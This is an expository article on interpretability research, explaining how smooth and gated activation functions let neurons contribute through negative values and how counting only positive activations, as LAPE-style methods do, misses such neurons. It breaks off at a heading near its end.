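# What neuron identification misses when it counts only positive activations

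## What a neuron computes under ReLU, GELU and gated activations

Neuron identification is a part of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks work internally. It is the search for the individual neurons that one ability of a network depends on. In a language model, that ability might be processing French or matching a verb to its subject. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A model of ordinary size has several hundred thousand neurons, and each produces a number, its activation, at every token. A popular identification method is to run text of one kind through the model and count how often each neuron's activation is above zero.

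Counting only positive activations treats a neuron as inactive whenever its activation is zero or below. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) traces this practice to networks built on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. In those networks, a neuron contributes nothing unless its activation is above zero. Most language models now use smoother functions that let some negative values through, and most also multiply two numbers together inside each neuron. A neuron in such a model can contribute a good deal at a token where it counts as inactive.

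### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model learned for that token. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and each contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its opposite. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final sum.

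The layers alternate between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. The neurons are in the feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues note that a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

An ordinary neuron of this kind has input weights $w$, a nonlinearity $f$ and an output vector $v$. Both $w$ and $v$ are as long as the residual stream. The computation takes three steps:

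1. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, giving a vector $x$, and takes its dot product with the input weights. The result is the pre-activation, $g = w \cdot x$. It is large when $x$ points the same way as $w$, and negative when $x$ points the other way.
2. The nonlinearity turns the pre-activation into the activation, $a = f(g)$.
3. The layer adds $a$ times $v$ to the residual stream.

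The sign of the activation matters because of the last step. Suppose adding $v$ makes "again" more likely as the next token. An activation of 2 then raises the probability of "again", and an activation of −0.2 lowers it slightly. Only an activation of exactly zero leaves the residual stream unchanged.

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widens the residual stream into several vectors per token, with learned mixing between them. Each feed-forward layer still takes in and returns one vector of the usual length, so the account of a single neuron also applies there.

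### Three nonlinearities

The three functions that matter here are:

$$\text{ReLU}(g) = \max(0, g)$$

$$\text{GELU}(g) = g\,\Phi(g)$$

$$\text{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g), \quad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

In the second formula, $\Phi(g)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is at most $g$. In the third, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU and also tried SiLU, under the name sigmoid linear unit. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) proposed SiLU for reinforcement learning as the sigmoid-weighted linear unit. Many papers call SiLU Swish, but strictly Swish is a family of functions, $g\,\sigma(\beta g)$, and SiLU is the member with $\beta = 1$. *Searching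 for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) found Swish by automated search. As $\beta$ grows, Swish approaches ReLU.

ReLU, GELU and SiLU each multiply the pre-activation $g$ by a factor between 0 and 1. For ReLU, the factor jumps from 0 to 1 as $g$ passes zero. For GELU and SiLU, it rises gradually, so at $g = -1$ GELU keeps 16% of the pre-activation and SiLU keeps 27%. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe GELU as weighting inputs by their magnitude, rather than gating them by their sign as ReLU does.

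| $g$ | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | about −8 × 10⁻²³ | −0.0005 |
| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.0719 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.1587 | −0.2689 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.1543 | −0.1888 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8413 | 0.7311 |

As $g$ falls below zero, SiLU and GELU both dip and then rise back toward zero. SiLU's minimum is about −0.278, near $g = -1.28$, and GELU's is about −0.17, near $g = -0.75$.

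So a negative pre-activation gives a small negative output where ReLU would give zero. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) includes a short proof that SiLU's output is below zero for every negative input. But at $g = -1$ the SiLU output is more than a third as large as at $g = 1$, with the opposite sign. The best argument for ignoring negative activations is that the output never falls below −0.28 but has no upper limit, so in a plain ungated layer every activation larger than 0.28 in size is positive.

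The dip also makes activations ambiguous. Under SiLU, pre-activations of −4 and about −0.156 both give −0.072. In the first case the input points firmly away from the neuron's input weights, and in the second it is close to neutral, but someone who looks only at the activation cannot tell them apart. An activation near zero can mean a pre-activation near zero or a very negative one. The problem is milder for GELU in one respect, because its curve returns to zero much sooner. At $g = -4$, GELU is practically ReLU again, while SiLU still has a quarter of its full depth.

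Whether this matters depends partly on how often pre-activations fall in the dip. Ramachandran and colleagues plotted them for ResNet-32, an image classifier they trained with Swish, and found a large percentage between −5 and 0. The plot shows that the network often produces small negative values, but later layers might not use them. It therefore doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the dip is an important part of the function.

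### Gated layers

Most current language models add a second input to each neuron. The idea comes from the gated linear unit, or GLU, which Dauphin and colleagues designed for convolutional language models. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, brought it into the transformer's feed-forward layer and tried several nonlinearities in it. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$, and computes four numbers from the same $x$:

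- the pre-activation, $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$
- the gate activation, $a = \text{SiLU}(g)$, or $\text{GELU}(g)$ in some models
- the up value, $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$, which passes through no nonlinearity
- the gated product, $z = a \times u$

The layer then adds $z$ times the output vector to the residual stream. The layer is called SwiGLU when it uses SiLU, GEGLU (or GeGLU) when it uses GELU, and ReGLU when it uses ReLU.

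In the original GLU, the word "gate" was literal. The first factor was a sigmoid, always between 0 and 1, that let more or less of the second factor through. A SiLU gate can exceed 1, and it can also be negative, which flips the sign of the second factor.

Multiplying by the up value $u$ also removes the lower bound on negative activations. A neuron with $g = -1$ and $u = 6$ has a gate activation of only −0.27 but a gated product of −1.61. That is larger in size than the gated product of 1.46 for a neuron with $g = 1$ and $u = 2$, whose gate activation is 0.73. So a negative gate activation no longer implies a small contribution. The sign of $g$ alone also doesn't determine the sign of $z$, because $u$ can be positive or negative.

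The names for these quantities vary from paper to paper and can also depend on the model. Kong and colleagues point out that the matrix feeding the nonlinearity is the up projection in an ungated model such as Pythia, but the gate projection in a gated model such as Llama. "Up-projection output" therefore means $g$ in Pythia and $u$ in Llama. The table matches the four symbols to the notation in *Prox* (2026), a paper on making feed-forward layers cheaper to run, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025). The last column gives the labels in *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for browsing the neurons of gated models, whose terms largely follow the software library TransformerLens.

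| Quantity | *Prox* | Gerstner and Schütze | *GLUScope* |
|---|---|---|---|
| pre-activation $g$ | $xW_{\text{gate}}$ | $x_{\text{gate}}$ | hook_pre |
| gate activation $a$ | $h$ | $\text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}})$ | swish |
| up value $u$ | $u$ | $x_{\text{in}}$ | hook_pre_linear |
| gated product $z$ | $s$ | $\text{SwiGLU}(x_{\text{gate}}, x_{\text{in}})$ | hook_post |

The word "gate" has a second, confusing use in mixture-of-experts models, which split a feed-forward layer into many smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts and picks a few for each token. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) follows common usage in calling these scores gating weights, but they select whole experts and are unrelated to the gate inside a neuron. Neurons in an expert that isn't picked compute nothing for that token, so they are truly inactive, and this inactivity doesn't depend on the sign of any value.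 If the experts are gated layers, each neuron in the experts that run has its own values of $g$, $a$, $u$ and $z$.

SiLU gates are the most common choice. *Prox* lists Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 among the models that use them. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares Solar Open with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and names SiLU as the only component that all five models share. DeepSeek-AI say that any detail left unspecified for DeepSeek-V4 follows DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that it also uses SiLU. *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma models are the main family with GELU gates.

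Researchers still often use older models in interpretability experiments, such as Pythia, which has ungated GELU layers, and OPT, a model family from Meta that uses ReLU. Some newer models also use a form of ReLU. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses squared ReLU, which gives zero for a negative input and $g^2$ for a positive input $g$. A neuron with that function and no gate still contributes exactly when its activation is above zero.

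### Why models moved away from ReLU

The usual argument against ReLU is that it can make neurons stop learning during training. Each training step changes a weight slightly, in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. ReLU has zero slope below zero, so a neuron whose pre-activation is negative on every training input no longer learns. This is called the "dying ReLU" problem. GELU and SiLU have a nonzero slope almost everywhere below zero, so a neuron in that region can recover. Gerstner and Schütze write that this better behaviour in training is widely believed to explain the smooth functions' success.

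Early experiments found modest gains over ReLU. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an error of 20.74% with GELU against 21.77% with ReLU. Ramachandran and colleagues replaced ReLU with Swish in two large image classifiers and gained 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Elfwing and colleagues found less uniform results in game-playing networks. In a hard version of Tetris, SiLU averaged 214 against ReLU's 191 in shallow networks, but in deep networks the scores of 217 and 215 were not significantly different.

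The standard measure for language models is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood over a text, so a perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

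Shazeer used this measure to compare nonlinearities in a transformer trained to fill in missing stretches of text. A gated layer has three weight matrices where an ungated one has two. To keep the comparison fair, he cut the gated layers from 3,072 neurons to 2,048, which held the number of parameters and the amount of computation constant. The average negative log-likelihoods on unseen text, after full training, were:

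| Nonlinearity | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| SiLU | 1.683 | 1.636 |

Without a gate, the smooth functions did no better than ReLU. Adding the gate improved all three and put GELU and SiLU ahead by about 0.01. That lead is slight, since repeated shorter runs of the same models varied by 0.003 to 0.010. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports a similar pattern. Its ungated losses were 1.865 for ReLU, 1.863 for GELU and 1.865 for SiLU, and gating lowered ReLU's loss to 1.832 and GELU's to 1.807. In transformers, most of the benefit seems to have come from the gate's multiplication and a smaller part from the smooth curve.

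These models were small by present standards. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters and found a net advantage of 15–20% for SwiGLU, which grew with the compute budget. But the comparison changed the gate and the activation curve together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Nobody has a settled explanation for why gating helps. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Queiruga's 2026 conference paper, *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, points to the quadratic term that a gated layer gets from multiplying two linear functions of the input. For reconstructing a known function, the paper derives a loss that falls with the number of parameters $P$ as $P^{-3}$ for gated layers and $P^{-2}$ for ungated ones. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons poorly understood.

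Very little of this argument concerned what negative activations might be useful for. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested that the dip and the curvature might help a network approximate complicated functions, but they did not test the dip by itself. Language models got negative activations mostly as a by-product of choices about training and accuracy, and this history doesn't show whether trained models learned to use them.

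### Ablation

Researchers test whether a model relies on a neuron by ablating it and comparing the model's perplexity or test score before and after. Zero ablation replaces the neuron's activation with zero at every token, while mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average over some reference text. If perplexity rises sharply, the model was relying on that neuron.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results, especially with smooth activation functions. Suppose a neuron's activation stays near −0.2 on almost all text. The neuron then adds a nearly constant vector to the residual stream, and the later layers have been trained with that vector present. Zero ablation removes this constant, which may harm the model's performance even if the neuron's variation from token to token carried no information. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation.

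Gated layers also require choosing whether to replace the gate activation or the gated product $z$. Setting either to zero has the same result, because $z$ is zero both ways. Setting either to its mean gives different results, because the neuron still varies with $u$ when the gate activation is fixed but is constant when the gated product is fixed.

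## How activation-probability methods choose neurons

Activation-probability methods select neurons that are active much more often on one kind of text than on others. Many build on language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. LAPE scores each neuron from its activation rate in each language, which is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. The score is low when a neuron is active mainly in one or two languages.

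### The LAPE procedure

1. Run text in each language through the model. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese.
2. At every token, record whether each neuron's activation is above zero. In a gated model this means the gate activation $a$, and the up value $u$ plays no part.
3. For each language $k$, divide the number of tokens with a positive activation by the total number of tokens. This gives the activation rate $r_k$.
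4. Divide each of the neuron's rates by their sum, so that they add up to 1: $p_k = r_k / \sum_j r_j$.
5. Compute the entropy of these normalised rates:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

6. Drop every neuron whose activation rate is below a threshold in all languages. From the rest, keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of the neurons in the model.
7. Assign each remaining neuron to every language in which its rate exceeds the threshold.

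Suppose a neuron has an activation rate of 0.80 in French and 0.05 in each of English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.95, gives normalised rates of about 0.842 for French and 0.053 for each of the others. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.61 nats. A neuron with equal rates in all four languages would have the maximum entropy, ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. LAPE works well here because a count captures the difference between French, where the neuron is on for most tokens, and the other languages, where it is off for most tokens.

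The threshold is necessary because normalising keeps only the ratios between the rates. A neuron with rates of 0.008, 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.0005 also has an entropy of 0.61, although it is active on fewer than one French token in a hundred. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation rates, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. A neuron therefore had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language, which ruled out neurons for a single French word or construction, however specific they were.

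Tang and colleagues justify using zero as the threshold only by citing Nair and Hinton's 2010 paper on rectified linear units (ReLU). Their two main models use other activation functions, SiLU in LLaMA-2's gates and GELU in BLOOM. The count still has a clear meaning in those models. SiLU keeps the sign of its input, so the activation rate is the share of tokens with a positive pre-activation, as Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*.

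### The original results

Tang and colleagues tested their selection by zero ablation, which sets the chosen neurons to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, ablating one language's neurons raised perplexity mostly in that language. They also tried selecting neurons with an activation rate above 95%, selecting parameters by how much they changed during fine-tuning, and selecting at random. None of these alternatives gave a clear language-by-language pattern.

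Another alternative replaced the activation rate in the entropy formula with the mean activation, and the neurons it chose caused more damage across languages. This is weak evidence against using activation size, because the mean of a SiLU activation can be negative and entropy is not meaningful for negative shares.

The researchers then had the 70-billion-parameter model answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10:

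| Language | No neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero | The language's own neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 |

Ablating the French neurons also lowered the Spanish score to 2.29, almost as far as ablating the Spanish neurons did. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, perhaps because they share many characters.

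LAPE selected about 23,000 of this model's 2.29 million neurons. Each language had roughly 5,000 to 6,200 of them except English, which had 836. Tang and colleagues guessed that the dominant language in training needs fewer dedicated neurons. Another explanation is that English relies on neurons that are active in nearly every language, which an entropy score cannot single out.

Steering is the opposite test, in which the researchers raise neurons' activations and see whether the output changes language. LLaMA-2 often answered non-English questions in English. When Tang and colleagues raised the neurons for the question's language to their average activation in that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 0.40 to 0.99 for Indonesian and from 0.60 to 0.97 for Vietnamese. Content grades changed little, rising slightly in most languages and falling from 3.70 to 3.57 in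 Vietnamese.

Steering can succeed even with neurons that the model hardly depends on. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with LAPE's 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B switched output from six other languages into English with an average accuracy of 0.97. Yet replacing these neurons' activations with their averages over the other languages did not measurably damage the model's English.

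Later work on more languages found more mixed results. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages and four newer models. They asked a question in one language and tried to make the model answer in another without requesting that language in the prompt. Their best method set the source language's neurons to zero and added the target language's average activations to the target language's neurons. It worked 55.4% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 42.8% when they replaced the target neurons' activations with the averages.

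The location of the neurons also differed. Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer of LLaMA-2 70B and another concentration in the last few layers. Gurgurov and colleagues found few in the early layers of any of their models. A LAPE result from one model therefore doesn't show where another model processes language.

### Other scores and other categories

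A neuron can be useful for several related languages without being useful for all of them. To find such neurons, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, subtracted a multiple of the neuron's highest activation rate from the entropy:

$$\text{score} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k - \lambda \max_k r_k$$

Neurons still qualify by scoring low, so the new term favours neurons that are very active in at least one language. Compare the French neuron above with one whose rates are all a quarter lower, at 0.60 in one language and 0.0375 in the other three. Both have an entropy of 0.61, but with $\lambda = 1$ the French neuron scores −0.19 and the less active one scores 0.01. If $\lambda$ is too large, activity outweighs specificity. At $\lambda = 8$, for example, a neuron with a rate of 0.90 in all four languages would rank ahead of the French neuron.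 Zhang and colleagues therefore chose $\lambda$ automatically, so that neurons active in every language were not selected.

They again kept the lowest 1% and counted in how many of the ten languages each neuron's rate was among the top 5% of all rates. They called a neuron language-specific if the count was one and language-related if it was two to nine. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained for multilingual mathematics, ablating both groups hurt performance in a language more than ablating its language-specific neurons alone. English was again the exception. It had 46 language-specific neurons, against an average of 613 for the other languages, and removing its neurons made little difference.

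The formula can also be applied to categories other than human languages. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, used LAPE on eleven programming languages and English. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found neurons for most languages whose removal mainly hurt that language. It did not for C# or Java, whose internal representations were very similar to those of other programming languages. In CodeLlama 7B, it worked clearly only for English. Kargaran and colleagues also warn that LAPE is very sensitive to its thresholds.

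Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the same above-zero test to texts from six cultures. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy across cultures, then removed any that LAPE had linked to the corresponding language. They called the remaining neurons, on average 56.7% of those selected, "pure" culture neurons.

The subtraction may not have separated culture from language. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a replication in which the culture and language sets overlapped heavily, and its authors suspect that most of the culture neurons are really language neurons. The six cultures correspond to six languages, so a neuron that responds only to Danish will also look specific to Danish culture. Subtracting the LAPE set removes such a neuron only if it passed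 LAPE's cutoffs.

Researchers were still using the above-zero test in 2026. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the LAPE formula unchanged. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applies the test to models that take speech as input, counting positive gate activations for each combination of language and emotion.

### The contrastive selector

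Zhao, Choenni and colleagues proposed a simpler score for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The score, called contrastive activation margin (ConAct), is a neuron's highest activation rate across categories minus its second-highest. A neuron can be selected only for the category where its rate is highest.

The French neuron has a margin of 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A neuron with rates of 0.80, 0.78, 0.05 and 0.05 has a margin of only 0.02, although its entropy of 0.92 is well below the maximum. ConAct therefore gives low scores to neurons that two categories share. It also gives high scores to some neurons that LAPE would reject. Rates of 0.90, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give a large margin of 0.40 but an entropy of 1.35, close to the maximum. Because the margin uses the original rates, a neuron that is rarely active cannot score highly, so ConAct needs no separate threshold.

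The researchers tested the score on questions about 25 cultures, all in English to keep language out of the comparison. They computed activation rates from questions that the model had answered correctly, selected 1% of neurons for each culture and set their activations to zero. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions about the culture the neurons were selected for and on questions about other cultures.

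| Model | LAPE, same | LAPE, other | ConAct, same | ConAct, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.56 | +0.61 | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Pangea-7B | −0.74 | −0.37 | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −4.43 | −4.44 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

ConAct found more selective neurons than LAPE in all three models, though the effect was small in LLaVA. The comparison put LAPE at a disadvantage because it had to select 1% of neurons for each culture, whereas Tang and colleagues had selected 1% for all their languages together. Much of ConAct's advantage may also come from using the original rates. An even simpler score, the distance between a neuron's rate for one culture and its average rate, did nearly as well as ConAct in the other two models and slightly better in LLaVA.

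Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used ConAct with two categories in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, asking audio-language models whether a speaker describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. With two categories, the margin is the difference between the two activation rates. For each category, they selected the top 0.5% of neurons, using 15 recordings per category that the model had classified correctly and confidently.

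Their controls were stricter than those in most of this work. They compared each ablation with ablations of 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. In the model Kimi-Audio, ablating one set of "healthy" neurons changed the answer for 88% of the healthy speakers whom the model had classified correctly, compared with 16% for random sets. For the eight sets with the largest effects, they also drew control neurons with similar activation rates and mean gate activations. Six of the eight still had a significantly larger effect than these controls, so their influence did not come just from high activity.

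The result held in only three of the five models that were accurate enough to analyse. The four strongest sets of neurons also mostly shifted all answers in one direction and left the ranking of speakers by apparent impairment largely intact. So the neurons strongly influenced the model's verdict but didn't contain most of its diagnostic information.

### The case for counting

Counting activations takes little compute because it needs only forward passes (the ordinary computation a model does when it reads text) and one running total per neuron and category. Zhang and colleagues collected their activation rates on one dataset in 25 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. LAPE needs no labels beyond the language of each text, although the versions for images and audio need correct answers to choose which examples to count.

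In a ReLU model, the count of positive activations is also exactly how often a neuron contributes to the output, because it contributes only when its activation is above zero. Since the activation is never negative, the neuron's output vector alone determines the direction of its contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to a value it already takes in normal operation.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, recording only whether each neuron was active. They loaded one layer at a time, so they could run even the largest model on a single graphics card.

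Many neurons were "dead", meaning they stayed inactive across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, all in the first half of the network, over 70% of neurons were dead.

Voita and colleagues also searched for neurons that detect particular tokens. At least 95% of a neuron's activity had to fall on one to five tokens, and the neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 of these detectors, most of them for variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". For more than 80% of the detectors, the output vector pointed away from the tokens that activated the neuron. These neurons were therefore removing information about the current word while promoting possible next words. This inference from the output vector is safe because a ReLU activation is never negative,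 so it cannot reverse the vector.

Voita and colleagues also used activation counts to find neurons that respond to a token's position in the text. For each neuron, they computed the mutual information between position and whether the neuron was active, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons were active in alternating ranges of positions. Each neuron's ranges were shifted relative to the others', and together the ten neurons covered the whole text.

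ReLU doesn't guarantee dead neurons or this degree of sparsity. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had neither, and Voita and colleagues attribute this to the model rescaling the residual stream after each layer's computation instead of before it.

Counting positive activations also works in models that don't use ReLU. Tang and colleagues found that LAPE's neurons had language-specific effects in LLaMA-2, BLOOM, Mistral and Phi-2, as well as in OPT, which uses ReLU. In models with smooth or gated activations, however, the count misses some neurons that matter, and comparing whole activation distributions picks out more selective sets of neurons than LAPE does.

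## What a threshold at zero leaves out

A count of positive activations ignores what a neuron adds to the residual stream when its activation is below zero. Researchers who object to this usually do so in a sentence or two. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto and colleagues write that activation-based methods wind up "clipping negative activations to zero activation probability", although negative values also carry useful information. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) object to LAPE's zero threshold on the same grounds.

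Yamamoto and colleagues also point out that a text about a culture doesn't express that culture at every token. A rate taken over all tokens would dilute a culture neuron's response even in a ReLU model, so this second problem doesn't depend on negative values.

Written out in full, the argument about negative values has four premises:

1. Smooth and gated nonlinearities give nonzero outputs for negative pre-activations.
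2. These outputs vary with the input.
3. Later layers receive them.
4. A count of positive values doesn't record the variation.

The conclusion is that counting misranks neurons that do much of their work below zero.

### Which premises need evidence

The formulas for SiLU and GELU give nonzero outputs for negative inputs. A count of positive activations treats −0.01 and −0.27 the same, recording each as an inactive token.

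How much the outputs vary depends on the model. A neuron whose pre-activation always stayed below −10 would output practically zero every time, even under SiLU. Real pre-activations are often much closer to zero. Kong and colleagues plotted their distribution for Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, and found most values near zero, with several peaks on the negative side.

In gated models, most gate activations are negative. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that about 25% of gate activations in Llama 3.1 8B are positive, with layer averages between 16% and 48%. Each layer has about 14,300 neurons, so on average about 10,800 are negative at any token.

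Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers receive the negative values, but they may not use them. If a later neuron's input weights are at right angles to an output vector, adding more or less of that vector doesn't change the neuron's pre-activation. Contributions from thousands of neurons can also cancel. Only experiments on trained models can show whether later layers use the negative values, and Kong and colleagues' experiments indicate that models use them in processing grammar.

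The conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that the negative values distinguish languages or cultures in a way that the activation rate doesn't. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −0.5 in French and −1.5 in other languages. Most values are negative in every language, but the activation rate is 31% in French and 7% in the others, so the difference still shows up in the count.

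With the centres at −3 and −4, the gap between French and the other languages is as wide as before, but the rates of positive activation drop to 0.13% and 0.003%. SiLU still gives different outputs at the two centres, −0.14 and −0.07. The argument is therefore much stronger for neurons that almost never cross zero than for neurons that often do.

### Three meanings of "clipping"

People use "clipping" for three operations that have different consequences:

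- **ReLU** is part of the model. Training took place with the negative values already gone, so later layers never learned to expect them.
- **Thresholding** is part of the measurement. It reduces each activation to active or inactive in the researcher's records and leaves the model's predictions unchanged.
- **Clamping** is an intervention. It sets negative values to zero inside the running model, so later layers receive something different from what they received in training.

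The table applies each operation to a neuron at four pre-activations.

| Pre-activation | ReLU model | SiLU model | SiLU model, thresholded record | SiLU model, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −0.07 | inactive | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 | inactive | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | active | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 | active | 1.76 |

Yamamoto and colleagues use "clipping" to mean thresholding, which ignores negative activations when identifying neurons. Thresholding can lead a researcher to choose the wrong neurons, but it can't harm the model because it leaves the activations unchanged. Clamping sets negative activations to zero while the model runs, and any harm this does is evidence about whether the model uses negative values. Clamping doesn't turn a SiLU model into a ReLU model, because the positive outputs keep their SiLU values.

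Zero ablation, by contrast, removes both the positive and negative values of a neuron. Mondal and colleagues point out that zero is not a true off state in these models, where a neuron's usual value can be negative, although researchers often call zero ablation "deactivating" a neuron.

### Four patterns for one language

This example again uses four languages, with French as the target. A neuron can separate French from English, Chinese and Vietnamese in four ways, depending on which side of zero its values fall on. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found examples of all four in trained models and checked which of them LAPE selects. The rates below are illustrative.

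| Activations | Rate in French | Rate in each other language | Entropy (nats) | Result under LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French positive, rest negative | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.61 | found |
| French negative, rest positive | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.18 | missed |
| All positive, French at a different level | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.39 | missed |
| All negative, French at a different level | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.53 | removed by the rate threshold |

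**French negative, rest positive.** The rates add up to 2.45, so they normalise to about 0.020 for French and 0.327 for each of the other three languages. The entropy is 1.18 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39. Even if the neuron were never active in French, the entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10, because the other three rates are equal. With seven languages, that entropy would be 1.79 and the maximum 1.95, so adding languages makes such a neuron still harder to find. ConAct also misses it, because the two highest rates are equal and the margin is zero.

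Yet the threshold at zero keeps the relevant information here. It discards only how far below zero the French values lie, and the difference between the rates of 0.05 and 0.80 is as large as for the neuron that LAPE finds. LAPE misses this neuron because the entropy formula favors activity concentrated in a few languages over inactivity in one. It would also miss a ReLU neuron with the same rates that was off in French and on elsewhere.

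Suppose a neuron's activation is always positive but averages 3 in French and 1 in the other languages. Its activation rate is 1 in every language, so the entropy is at its maximum. The threshold misses the difference in magnitude, and this happens in ReLU networks too. Finding many such neurons would therefore be a reason to measure activation size, but not evidence that negative values matter.

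**Almost all activations are negative, but French ones sit at a different level.** This is the pattern that depends on smooth activation functions. Suppose pre-activations cluster around −1.3 in French and −4 elsewhere. SiLU turns these into about −0.28 and −0.07, whereas ReLU would give zero for both. If the neuron goes above zero on 2% of French tokens and 0.1% of others, its entropy is 0.53, a better (lower) score than the 0.61 of the neuron that LAPE finds.

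The rate threshold then removes the neuron. Like Tang and colleagues, Kargaran and colleagues required a rate above one half in at least one language (0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B). Lowering the threshold would keep the neuron, but also many that respond to a single French word. Both kinds are positive on a small share of French tokens, so counting positive activations doesn't distinguish a rare response from a shift in the whole distribution.

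The evidence on how common these patterns are comes mostly from English. The distribution-aware paper selected neurons by comparing their full activation distributions in seven languages. In three models, 63–72% of the English neurons it found had a negative average activation on English text. For every other language the share was 9% or less.

Most of these English neurons probably follow the pattern of low activation on the target language and positive activation on the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, their activations averaged 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages. LAPE could in principle find many of them by applying a better formula to the same counts. The paper's four example neurons show that the all-negative pattern exists, but not that it is common.

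### Absolute values

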